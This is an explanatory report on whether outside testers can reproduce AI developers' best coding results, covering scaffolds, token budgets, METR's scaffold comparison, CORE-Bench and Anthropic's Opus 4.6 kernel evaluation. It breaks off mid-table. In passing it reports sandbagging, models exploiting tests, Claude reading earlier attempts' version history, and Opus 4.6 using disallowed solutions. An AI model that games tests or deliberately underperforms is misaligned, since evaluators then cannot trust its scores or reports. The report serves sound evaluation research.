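# Can outside testers reproduce AI developers' best coding results?

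## What a coding score depends on

AI developers such as OpenAI and Google publish scores for how well their models write and repair software. Government bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute, and a few independent organisations also test these models, partly so that the public doesn't have to rely on a company's claims about its own product. A coding score depends on the model, the software that runs it, the computing power it can use and any further training it has had. The developer controls all of these, so outside testers don't work under the same conditions. If a developer's staff can get more from a model than an outside tester can, the tester's result may understate what the model can do.

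Researchers use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task, through prompts, tools, more computing power or further training. Under-elicitation is testing that leaves a score below what the model could reach. The elicitation gap is the difference between the best result a developer can get on a task and the result an outside tester gets.

### A bug fix, step by step

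A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to continue a piece of text. The text goes in and comes out as tokens, which are often shorter than a word. A model cannot open a file or run a program by itself. The software that lets it do so is called a scaffold. It gives the model tools, manages its memory and runs it in a loop.

The sample coding task in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Claude's developer, Anthropic, asks a model to fix a website that lets people log in with an empty password field. The grader, the logic that scores an attempt, can be as simple as two tests. One submits an empty password, the other submits no password, and the fixed site must reject both.

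The scaffold manages the steps between the request and the grading. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes them for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, some facts about the working folder and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, here perhaps a command to print the file that checks passwords. The scaffold runs that command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. In later rounds, the model might run the existing tests, edit the password check and run the tests again. ByteByteGo's newsletter article *How OpenAI Codex Works* gives much the same sequence for a bug in a login module, with an extra round to fix a style error. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call.

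Small choices in this loop can determine the outcome. A scaffold that cuts long test output to its first fifty lines may drop the one line that shows the error. Every round also adds to the prompt, so a long job can fill the context window, the largest number of tokens a model can handle in a single call. A simpler scaffold may stop when the window is full, but Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a set length.

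The token budget is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that the model may read and write before the tester ends the run. It covers the whole attempt, unlike the context window, which limits a single call. Almost any budget is enough for the login fault, but on a job that takes a person a week, a small budget can end the run while the model is still making progress.

The model itself can also vary. Developers save copies of a model's weights during training, called checkpoints, and their staff may already be using a later checkpoint than the one outsiders have. A finished model can also be fine-tuned, which means training it further on chosen examples or tasks, such as several thousand fixed login bugs. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so to fine-tune a model, outsiders need either its weights or a fine-tuning service run by the developer.

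Engineers often call a scaffold a harness, but usage varies, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) tries to clarify the terms. Anthropic uses "evaluation harness" for the separate infrastructure that hands out tasks, records the runs and grades them. Anthropic also points out in its guide that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold working together, and this section builds on that point.

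Evaluators sometimes summarize a model's results on many tasks as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The independent evaluator METR explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it keeps up to date. METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to do most of them and records how long they take, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

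A model's time horizon does not predict how it will do on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. The horizon also depends on how METR runs the tests. METR chooses the scaffold using a small set of practice tasks, then runs each test task six times, up to a token and time limit.

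### The score as a function

It helps to write the score as *S*(*m*, *s*, *b*, *f*), the share of tasks solved with checkpoint *m*, scaffold *s*, token budget *b* and fine-tuning *f*. The elicitation gap is then

*G* = *S*(developer's best) − *S*(tester's),

where the developer's best is the highest score over all the combinations open to the developer. If the developer's checkpoint is a later one, part of *G* is simply the difference between two models, and no skill on the tester's side will close it. Usually whatever the tester can try, the developer can try as well, so a complete search by both could not leave *G* below zero. Real searches are partial, and an outsider who hits on a better scaffold can come out ahead.

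The formula assumes that both sides use the same tasks, the same grader and the same number of attempts. A model that solves a task half the time has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of solving it at least once in three independent attempts, so a developer's best-of-three result isn't directly comparable to a tester's result from a single attempt. Graders can matter even more. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether models can reproduce published research results. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. With these problems fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. Because the grading and the scaffold changed together, it is unclear from these scores how much the scaffold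 contributed.

An invented example shows why such attributions are hard even with clean data. A developer and a tester start with the same checkpoint and the same 100 tasks. With the tester's plain scaffold, small budget and no fine-tuning, the model solves 40 tasks. With the developer's own scaffold, a large budget and fine-tuning, it solves 70. The table shows how many tasks it solves under each combination of scaffold, budget and fine-tuning.

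| Scaffold | Fine-tuning | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 40 | 42 |
| Plain | Yes | 48 | 51 |
| Developer's | No | 46 | 62 |
| Developer's | Yes | 52 | 70 |

How many points each factor adds to the tester's score of 40 depends on the order of the changes. Swapping the scaffold first raises the score to 46, a larger budget then raises it to 62, and fine-tuning raises it to 70. In this order, the scaffold accounts for 6 of the 30 points gained and the budget for 16. If the budget increase comes before the scaffold swap, the score goes from 40 to 42 and then to 62, so the budget accounts for 2 points and the scaffold for 20. Fine-tuning adds 8 points if it comes last in either order, but 9 if it comes between the budget increase and the scaffold swap.

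The shares change because the factors interact. The plain scaffold stops when the context window is full, so most of the extra tokens go unused, while the developer's scaffold can use them. Without fine-tuning, the new scaffold alone adds 6 points and the larger budget alone adds 2, but together they add 22, which is 14 more than the sum of their separate effects. One fair way to divide the total is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each factor's contribution over all six possible orders of adding the factors. It gives the scaffold about 12.3 points, the budget 9.8 and fine-tuning 7.8. Calculating it requires all eight runs, and adding a second checkpoint would double that to sixteen. A study that changes only the scaffold measures its effect for one model at one budget, and the result may not hold for other models or budgets.

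Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI agents, describes one such case. A newer model seemed to do much better on an evaluation that involved database queries. Buleandra, an Anthropic engineer, read the transcripts and saw that the newer model usually limited the number of rows its queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After he fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared. The account is second-hand and gives no figures, but it shows how a difference between two models can depend on the software around them.

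### What a failure leaves open

Repairing the login fault under fair conditions shows that a model can do it, but a failure may come from a lack of ability, a poor scaffold or too few tokens. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, a 2024 paper by Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

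Let *C* be the highest value of *S* that a given model could reach with any scaffold, budget and fine-tuning. If the grading is sound and luck plays no part, every measured score is at most *C*, so a score above some threshold proves that *C* is above it too. A score below the threshold doesn't show whether *C* is also below it unless one knows how far below *C* the score might be.

A new scaffold can raise a model's score greatly. Barnett and Thiergart cite CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a class of memory faults called buffer overflows. A project named Naptime gave the same model a new scaffold, and the figure rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. That was in 2024, with a model that had little training for this kind of work. Barnett and Thiergart say later models may need less help from scaffolds, though they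 call this prediction very uncertain. The example therefore doesn't show how much scaffolds usually raise scores today.

A rule-out is a finding that a model is below a capability threshold, and it holds only if the test drew out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list adequate elicitation among the assumptions behind any such finding and want regulators to make developers state and defend it. In the invented example, a threshold of 60 tasks would clear the model on the tester's score of 40, although the developer already gets 70. The tester could add a safety margin for elicitation methods nobody has tried yet, but a margin of 15 would bring the score only to 55 and still wrongly clear the model. The finding therefore depends on the size of the margin, and Barnett and Thiergart see no principled way to tell whether a test has drawn out a model's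 full ability.

A 60% score on a standard set of questions helps predict how a model will do on further questions from that set, but is much less useful for predicting how it will do on real work. Some failures are also caused by faulty tasks. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is most likely broken.

### Whose efforts a test must match

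Some tests may still be able to support an upper limit. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, distinguishes two aims that use similar techniques. Human-bounding elicitation is meant to establish an upper limit on what people could achieve by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning a model. Generalization-bounding elicitation is meant to establish an upper limit on what the model might do by itself when inputs in real use trigger behaviour that the test did not. Testers pursuing the second aim have to account for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms during a test.

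Redwood Research thinks the check for human-bounding is fairly simple in concept, as long as conditions stay fixed. It compares the labour and skills of a team of testers with those of the people of concern. The essay imagines 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors would probably outnumber the terrorists and be more skilled. The same team could not stand in for the whole open-source community, and the tests must be repeated when scaffolds or training methods improve.

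Whether outsiders can reproduce a developer's coding results depends mainly on whether they can get as much out of the model as the developer's own engineers can. Those engineers know the model, can fine-tune it and may have later checkpoints. METR says that a time-horizon evaluation typically takes it at least one to two weeks. A small outside team on that schedule might well match an amateur attacker, so its result could be good evidence about misuse by amateurs, but it would be weaker evidence about what the developer can do in-house.

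Sandbagging is only marginally relevant to whether outside testers can reproduce a developer's results. A model that deliberately underperformed in every test would lower both the developer's score and the tester's, so the two scores could be nearly equal but both too low.

### When the tester's score is too high

A tester's score can also overstate useful ability. Evaluators check the records of their runs for cheating, but faults in the set-up can inflate a result too. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. Anthropic also describes METR tasks in which the instructions were to reach a stated score but the grader required a higher one, so models that ignored the instructions did better than models that followed them.

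Even a grader that works correctly may check too little. The login repair may pass both tests even though no maintainer would accept the code. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when it judges the work as a whole rather than by automatic tests, and it warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. Its human times also come from people new to the project, who are probably slower than professionals who know the code. Because of these faults, an outside score can overstate how useful a model is even when under-elicitation makes it lower than the developer's score on the same tasks.

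Some proposals attach consequences to such scores. Barnett and Thiergart discuss "red lines" and "yellow lines", capability thresholds beyond which a developer would have to stop or proceed only with extreme caution. A coding trigger is a level of AI coding ability that governments plan to respond to once someone observes it. A tester who fails to bring out a model's full ability can therefore delay the response, and the length of the delay depends on how fast models improve.

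## METR's own scaffolds against Claude Code and Codex

In September 2024, METR tested o1-preview, the first OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. With METR's existing scaffold, an agent running o1-preview did much worse than one running GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. After four days of work on the scaffold, it matched the best public model, and METR expected more work to raise its score further. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable, so METR could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's abilities.

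The episode is two years old and is weak evidence about current models. However, it produced Triframe, a scaffold that METR's staff first developed for o1-preview and still used in early 2026. By then Anthropic and OpenAI had put a great deal of work into their own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and critics suspected that METR's scaffolds were lowering the scores it measured. In February 2026, METR published a comparison of its scaffolds with the two agents.

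### Which failures count

Under the elicitation guidelines METR set out in March 2024, evaluators split their tasks into a development set and a test set. They improve the agent on the development set and score it on the test set, which keeps them from tuning the agent to the tasks that determine its score. The model should start with basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, and with the best scaffold available.

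Evaluators then read the failed runs and sort them by the type of failure. A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are a scaffold that accidentally cuts off the task instructions, a refusal on ethical grounds, and an agent that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of tokens left. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. METR also counts some failures as tradeoffs, where a fix for one task may hurt performance on another. For instance, an agent may run out of tokens if it checks every step but make more mistakes if it hurries.

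Evaluators fix spurious failures, even on the test set, by rerunning the task or counting the run as a success. They try to remove real failures on the development set, but any that remain on the test set count against the model. Evaluators can treat tradeoffs as either kind of failure. They may stop work on the development set once they have removed the spurious failures and dealt with every major type of failure, or with the top five causes if new types keep emerging.

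Afterwards, the evaluators explain every test run that fell short of the best score. They also state that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically, and ideally a second team tries to prove them wrong. METR suggests testing the procedure on a password-locked model, which is trained to act less capable until it sees a password. If the procedure works, the lock should not change the final score.

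Results depend heavily on which failures evaluators think they can fix. METR treats a bad habit, such as giving up early, as spurious if an attentive person without special knowledge could spot and correct it, and if the errors are mostly in one direction. METR had not run a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines, which it called informed guesses. The five-cause rule also limits only the tester's effort, and engineers who work on a product for months can address many more causes.

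### What OpenAI's training added and what METR added

METR (2024) also measured how much of an agent's performance came from OpenAI's post-training and how much METR's own staff could add. Post-training is further training that turns a raw model, which only continues text, into one that follows instructions. METR ran the raw version of GPT-4 and OpenAI's March and June 2023 releases on 195 tasks with a budget of 500,000 tokens each. Coding and computer administration made up just over a third of the tasks by weight, and question answering and reasoning made up most of the rest.

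With the same simple scaffold, the raw model succeeded on 5% of the tasks (±2) and the June release on 30% (±6). METR then improved the scaffold for the June release, adding tools for file editing, browsing and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked one. These changes raised the score to 38%, a gain of 8 points that was not statistically significant, compared with 26 points from OpenAI's post-training.

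Both figures are rough. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 5% score is probably too low and the 26-point gain too high. The 8-point gain may be too low, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service and left out some obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations. Two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a LangChain version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent with the same model.

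If the pattern still holds, outsiders get most of a developer's elicitation with the released model. The equivalent of the 26 points from post-training is already included, so they only have to find the equivalent of the 8 points from scaffolding. If a developer kept its best post-training for internal use, outsiders would not get that gain, however good their scaffolds were.

### The February 2026 comparison

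METR's simpler scaffold, ReAct, is a loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Before each action in Triframe, an advisor suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions, and several raters compare the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the top-rated action. The same model fills every role.

Codex is a simple loop too, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code's main agent also runs in a loop, but can start subagents to search the code or plan the next steps. Both products give the model much more elaborate instructions than METR's scaffolds do, including advice to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Each developer has optimised its product for its own models, whereas METR has not tuned ReAct or Triframe to any one model family.

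METR already had time horizons for Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. One of its researchers then measured them for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex, using Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for running evaluations, and the new task suite that METR (2026) introduced in January. In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 had done better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so each product seems to have been compared with whichever of METR's two scaffolds worked better for its model.

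Neither product clearly outperformed METR's scaffolds. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and with GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Bootstrapping estimates how much a result depends on which tasks happened to be in the test. Each of the many samples is drawn at random from the real results, with repeats allowed, and is the same size as the original set. One scaffold beats another in a sample if its time horizon is longer there.

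The 50.7% is the share of redrawn sets in which Claude Code had the longer horizon, not the share of tasks solved. Two equally good scaffolds would be expected to produce a share of about half. Codex had the longer horizon in about one set in seven, so the GPT-5 results lean towards Triframe. Neither difference is significant at the usual 5% level, since a two-sided test would need a share below 2.5% or above 97.5%.

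These percentages don't show how large a difference the test could have missed. If, for illustration, the ratio of the two horizons had a standard error of half a doubling, the 50.7% would be compatible with a Claude Code horizon anywhere from half to twice ReAct's. The 14.5% puts the GPT-5 estimate about 1.06 standard errors in Triframe's favor, so the 95% range for Codex would run from about 0.35 to 1.4 times Triframe's horizon. METR's finding that Claude Code and Codex were not clearly better than its own scaffolds is weaker than a finding that they were equally good.

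To check whether the set-up had put the products at a disadvantage, the researcher read the transcripts for tasks on which Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than METR's scaffold. In some cases, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and the researcher rescored those runs. This check was more likely to help the products than METR's scaffolds, but the products still did not outperform them. An automated scan also looked for cheating, which could have made scores too high, and the runs it flagged were reviewed manually.

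Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 had 16 million, regardless of scaffold. Because Claude Code and Codex might need more tokens, the researcher plotted each agent's score at different token counts, counting unfinished runs as failures. The curve for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code had not clearly levelled off, but a rerun with 32 million tokens barely changed the preliminary time horizon. On other tasks, the UK AI Security Institute has seen agents keep improving with larger budgets.

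Some behaviour in the transcripts suited a product that works with a user. GPT-5 with Codex often ended a run with a short report and an offer to do more, such as commit the changes to git, although no user was there to reply. Opus 4.5 with Claude Code once followed a four-step plan, found at step four that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. On a task with a limited number of queries, it used most of them in an automated script that never printed the results.

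METR's guidelines class some such behaviour as spurious, including waiting for a user's approval and assuming a person will do part of the work. An evaluator who followed the guidelines fully would have fixed these failures and rerun the tests. The researcher thinks small changes, such as a prompt not to give up early, could improve the products moderately.

### Public products and private tools

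The comparison used Codex with plain GPT-5, not GPT-5-Codex, the version that OpenAI specialised for coding. The researcher thought GPT-5-Codex might well work better with the Codex scaffold, but doubted that it would more than double the horizon. That still allows for a substantial gap, such as a horizon 1.8 times as long. There is some evidence against a gap that large, because METR had tried Codex when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later specialised model, and saw no major improvement over its own scaffolds. It had also seen no major improvement in initial experiments with Claude Code, using Sonnet 3.7 in April 2025 and later Opus 4.

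METR's result removes one reason to expect a large elicitation gap, but it doesn't cover tools that a developer keeps in-house. Anthropic, for example, has reported that Opus 4.6 with an experimental scaffold achieved a 427-fold speed-up of a kernel, a small program that does heavy arithmetic on a chip.

The result also comes from agents working alone, whereas in normal use a person often checks on Claude Code or Codex and corrects it. METR (2026) raised the same issue when it found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that had passed automatic tests. Unlike a human developer, the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback. AI companies' own engineers can give such feedback every day, so a product could help them a lot without raising autonomous test scores.

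### Where the scaffold made more difference

Other evaluators have measured larger effects. Epoch AI, a research organisation that benchmarks many developers' models, compared scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects. Switching the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15%. Epoch AI considers the scaffold the biggest single influence on agents' results, especially with weaker models.

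Epoch AI later found that its own scores had been too low. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, performance improved significantly in February 2026 after it upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits together, so the scaffold's share of the gain is unknown. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) warns of increasing contamination, meaning that models may have seen the problems in training. A model that saw a fix in training may need less help from its scaffold, so these figures may not carry over to new code.

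The widest gaps come from CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce published research. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the benchmark's developers, replacing their scaffold, CORE-Agent, with Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 78%, and correcting the tasks and grading raised it to 95%. Claude Code also cost less, at about $87 for the run compared with $169 for CORE-Agent, as listed on the leaderboard's pages for *Claude Code* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*.

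In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) corrected the benchmark's faulty tasks, added new ones and tested more models. The table combines their results with those in the earlier post. The developer's product is Codex for GPT-5.4 and Claude Code for the other models.

| Model | Version of the test | CORE-Agent | Developer's product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | Original, 45 tasks | 51% | 42% |
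| Sonnet 4 | Original, 45 tasks | 33% | 47% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Original, 45 tasks | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.5 | Original, 45 tasks | 42% | 78% |
| Opus 4.5 | Corrected, 39 tasks | 82% | 90% |
| Opus 4.6 | Corrected, 39 tasks | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | Corrected, 39 tasks | 51% | 95% |

On the corrected test, Claude Code's lead over CORE-Agent, the outside scaffold, shrank from 36 points to 8 with Opus 4.5, and CORE-Agent led by 8 points with Opus 4.6. Each 8-point difference is only three tasks, and the Claude models ran with reasoning on in Claude Code but not in CORE-Agent. The gap with GPT-5.4 is 17 tasks, too large to attribute to chance.

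The logs show how GPT-5.4 failed those tasks. With CORE-Agent, it read answers off images of figures in 56% of runs, compared with 1% with Codex. This often went wrong when the agent resorted to it after the original code had failed. Across all the scaffolds, agents succeeded 95% of the time when they repaired a paper's code and 68% when they rewrote it. Agents chose repairs much more often with Codex than with CORE-Agent.

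Part of the gap came from CORE-Agent's links to the data, which in one task pointed to a folder that did not exist. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the published result and submitted the wrong figure, while Opus 4.6 found a similar fault, replaced the links and solved the task. Under METR's guidelines, the broken links would count as a bug for the evaluator to fix, so the 44-point gap overstates what a careful outside tester would lose.

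*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) also found large effects from changing the scaffold, in a controlled comparison on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks such as web research and reading files. Starace ran five models with each of three scaffolds: a ReAct loop, one that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and one that writes a full plan before acting. Each combination was run three times on 139 questions. On the harder questions, Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. GPT-5.5's scores on the same questions differed by only 6 points between its best and worst scaffolds.

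The 28-point gap for Opus excludes runs that hit a fault in Anthropic's interface. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. ReAct also had a web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor. In Starace's statistical model, the two scaffolds that shared a set of tools helped Opus by nearly the same amount, so ReAct's tools may explain much of its deficit. Starace ran every model with reasoning switched off, which a tester seeking maximum performance would not do.

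Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but on the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from scaffolding. For coding, he cites Pimpale and colleagues, who got Claude Sonnet 3.5 to score 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with more.

Faults like CORE-Agent's broken links are common. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases that various groups found by reading the records of their runs. In some studies, errors in using tools accounted for more than 50% of failed tasks, although the model itself can cause such errors. Adding missing tools frequently improved performance by over 10%. In another case, a scoring fault in HCAST, one of METR's own task sets, led METR to underestimate Sonnet 4.5 by 16%.

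Gundlach, Brown and colleagues tried to estimate the overall effect of scaffolds from a Princeton leaderboard with 18 models and several benchmarks, including CORE-Bench. After allowing for the benchmark and the cost of each run, they found that scaffolds explained more of the remaining variation in scores than models did. However, most of the scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate the scaffold's effect from the benchmark's. They call the work a first pass, and Claude did the data analysis. They also suggest that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code while adapting Claude Code to Claude, which outsiders could not easily copy. Their data can't show whether Anthropic does this.

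### Why the results differ

METR compared Claude Code and Codex with the scaffolds that its staff use for most of their time-horizon measurements and keep checking for faults. Many of the larger effects of changing scaffolds come from a scaffold with missing tools, broken links or outdated instructions. CORE-Agent's developers suspect that its detailed instructions helped weaker models but now hinder stronger ones. Once a scaffold gives the model a working command line, reliably shows it the output and handles long jobs, a public product may have little to add on tasks like METR's.

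The studies also report their results differently. The "up to 11%" figure is the largest difference among several scaffolds, and Starace's 28 points is the largest of ten gaps. METR, by contrast, reported results for both pairs it tested.

Comparing time horizons can also miss a moderate effect. On METR's curve, the log-odds of success fall by a fixed amount each time the task length doubles. If a model completes 12-minute tasks 80% of the time and one-hour tasks 50% of the time, its log-odds fall by about 0.6 per doubling. A new scaffold that raised its success on one-hour tasks to 60% would add about 0.4 to the log-odds, and the 50% horizon would grow by 0.68 doublings, to about 1.6 hours. With the standard error of half a doubling assumed earlier, METR's comparison would fail to detect that improvement about three times in four. A gain of the size Epoch AI saw with GPT-5 could therefore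 exist on METR's tasks without the measured difference being statistically significant.

Outside testers also have different aims. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* uses the same basic scaffold, Terminus-2, for every model to keep the comparison fair. Epoch AI says a standard scaffold is usually enough for comparing models, but that assessing frontier capabilities requires products such as Claude Code. To find the highest score a model can reach, Gundlach and colleagues recommend running several scaffolds and taking the best result. A tester who wants to know whether a model has passed a capability threshold should do the same, and METR's evidence suggests including a well-maintained simple loop among those scaffolds.

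METR said it expected to repeat the comparison as new models came out, but it does not appear to have published a repeat since February 2026. It still used ReAct as its reference when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that METR estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted exploits of the tests as failures. When it counted them as successes, the result exceeded the range in which METR considers its test reliable. With models this capable, a better scaffold could improve performance in ways that METR's current tasks are too short to measure.

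## The same model with two scaffolds: Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra

METR found no clear advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its own scaffolds, but anyone can use those two products. A developer's in-house tools are harder to assess because outsiders know only what the developer publishes about them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports one such result, in which the model's best run on a single programming task was more than twice as good with an experimental scaffold as with Anthropic's standard one.

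### Making a kernel faster

The task was kernel optimisation. A kernel is a small program that does arithmetic on a chip, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, and optimising it means rewriting it to produce the same output in less time. A simple kernel might fetch a number from the chip's main memory every time it uses that number. Fetching usually takes much longer than multiplying, so the arithmetic units are idle most of the time. A programmer can instead load a block of numbers into a small, fast memory and use each number many times before fetching the next block. Other changes spread the work over more arithmetic units, or combine two steps so that the intermediate results never go back to main memory.

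The speedup is the old running time divided by the new one. Separate improvements roughly multiply, so changes that make a kernel 5, 4 and 10 times faster could together make it 200 times faster. A program can time every version and check its output, which makes the task convenient for testing AI agents. AI companies also have a direct interest in the task because faster kernels let them train and run models on fewer chips.

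Anthropic estimates that a 4-fold speedup on its task represents about 1 hour of expert work, a 200-fold speedup about 8 hours and a 300-fold speedup about 40 hours. By these estimates, a 300-fold speedup takes five times as many hours as a 200-fold speedup, but the running time is only a third shorter.

With the standard scaffold, Opus 4.6's best speedup was 190-fold, just short of the 8-hour mark. With the experimental scaffold, it was 427-fold, well beyond the 40-hour mark. A speedup about 2.2 times as large therefore corresponds to more than 5 times as much estimated human time. Anthropic gives no estimate for speedups above 300-fold, so the number of hours that corresponds to a 427-fold speedup is unclear.

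Anthropic ran the test to help decide whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, which is a threshold in its safety policy. It thought the kernel result suggested that current tooling, not a fundamental limit of the model, was holding back some of the model's ability. Anthropic still concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but called the case for that conclusion more tenuous than for any previous model. A tester with only the standard scaffold would have had less reason to doubt the conclusion.

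### Weaknesses of the kernel result

The result comes from one task, and Anthropic reports no other test in this group with the experimental scaffold. Kernel optimisation probably benefits more from a good scaffold than most coding does, because an agent can try many versions, time each one and keep the fastest. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real Python issues, Anthropic tried a prompt that told Opus 4.6 to use its tools more than 100 times if possible and to write its own tests first. The score rose from 80.8% to 81.4%. Only the prompt changed, but the result shows that extra elicitation can also add very little.

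Both speedups are also the best of several runs. Anthropic ran each of these tests 30 times and usually reported the maximum, but it doesn't say how many times it ran them with the experimental scaffold. More runs, or a scaffold that tries many versions within a run, would raise the maximum even if the model became no better at writing kernels.

A rough calculation suggests that extra runs alone would not explain the gap. The model's mean speedup was above 100-fold and its best was 190-fold. If the speedups are log-normal, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve, then one standard deviation is at most a factor of about 1.4. The best of 300 runs would then typically be around 250-fold, still far below 427-fold. This estimate could be too low if the model found a much better method in a few runs, because the distribution would then have a longer tail.

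Anthropic also doesn't describe the experimental scaffold, which may have given the model better tools for measuring performance, more tokens, or several agents working at once. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether they could have built something similar in a week or would have needed Anthropic's knowledge of the model. Anthropic says it also worked to improve the standard scaffold, refining the prompts by studying failures and experimenting with external memory and different context lengths.

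The two results may have come from different checkpoints. Anthropic tested several checkpoints of Opus 4.6 and says that many of its dangerous-capability results come from whichever one scored highest. It attributes both results to Opus 4.6, but some of the difference between them could come from differences in the checkpoints' training.

In two subtasks of a kernel evaluation, Opus 4.6 consistently used solutions that the instructions explicitly disallowed. Anthropic does not say whether this affected the 427-fold run. It believes that such problems did not change its overall picture of the model, partly because it didn't rely on the automated tests to rule out the threshold. Anthropic corrected the document on four dates up to 6 March 2026, but none of the listed changes concerns the kernel result.

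Anthropic's review of the runs also found that Opus 4.6 sometimes kept working after it had a good solution and introduced bugs late in the run. A scaffold could reduce the harm from these bugs by saving the best version so far and submitting it. Outside testers could make this ordinary improvement too, though it is unknown whether the experimental scaffold included it.

### The staff survey

Because Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools had a more than 50% chance of turning the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Answering partly required a forecast of future elicitation, which outside testers would find hard to make because they don't know what tools the developer is working on.

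Eleven of the 16 thought replacement was unlikely even with three months of work, three thought it was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Several of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reports that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or was more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 of 16.

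The follow-up may well have cleared up misunderstandings, but Anthropic doesn't describe a similar follow-up with the 11 who had said replacement was unlikely, and they could have misread the question too. Contacting only the five could lower the count but not raise it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the AI blogger thezvi wondered whether the conversations reminded staff how important it was not to say yes.

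He also objected to the 50% cut-off. If all 16 had put the chance of replacement at 40%, the survey would still have reported 0 of 16, even though none of them would have ruled replacement out. Peter Barnett, whose work on rule-outs came up earlier, said that relying on a survey went against the spirit of Anthropic's original safety policy. Still, thezvi found it reasonable to conclude that Opus 4.6 was close to the threshold but hadn't reached it.

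Staff comments are consistent with better scaffolds helping, though not quickly. Several respondents thought the model had enough "raw power" for entry-level research and sometimes finished week-long tasks in under a day with some human guidance. They thought it was held back by its tools, its scaffolding and its weak grasp of context, and that fixing these problems would take significant effort. Others mentioned poor judgment about simple solutions and difficulty revising plans when new information came in. Anthropic doesn't report whether the 16 respondents knew about the experimental scaffold when they answered.

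### How long the better scaffold was ahead

Two months later, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for a newer and stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. It includes results for the same kernel task:

| Model | Scaffold | Best speedup | Anthropic's estimate of equivalent human work |
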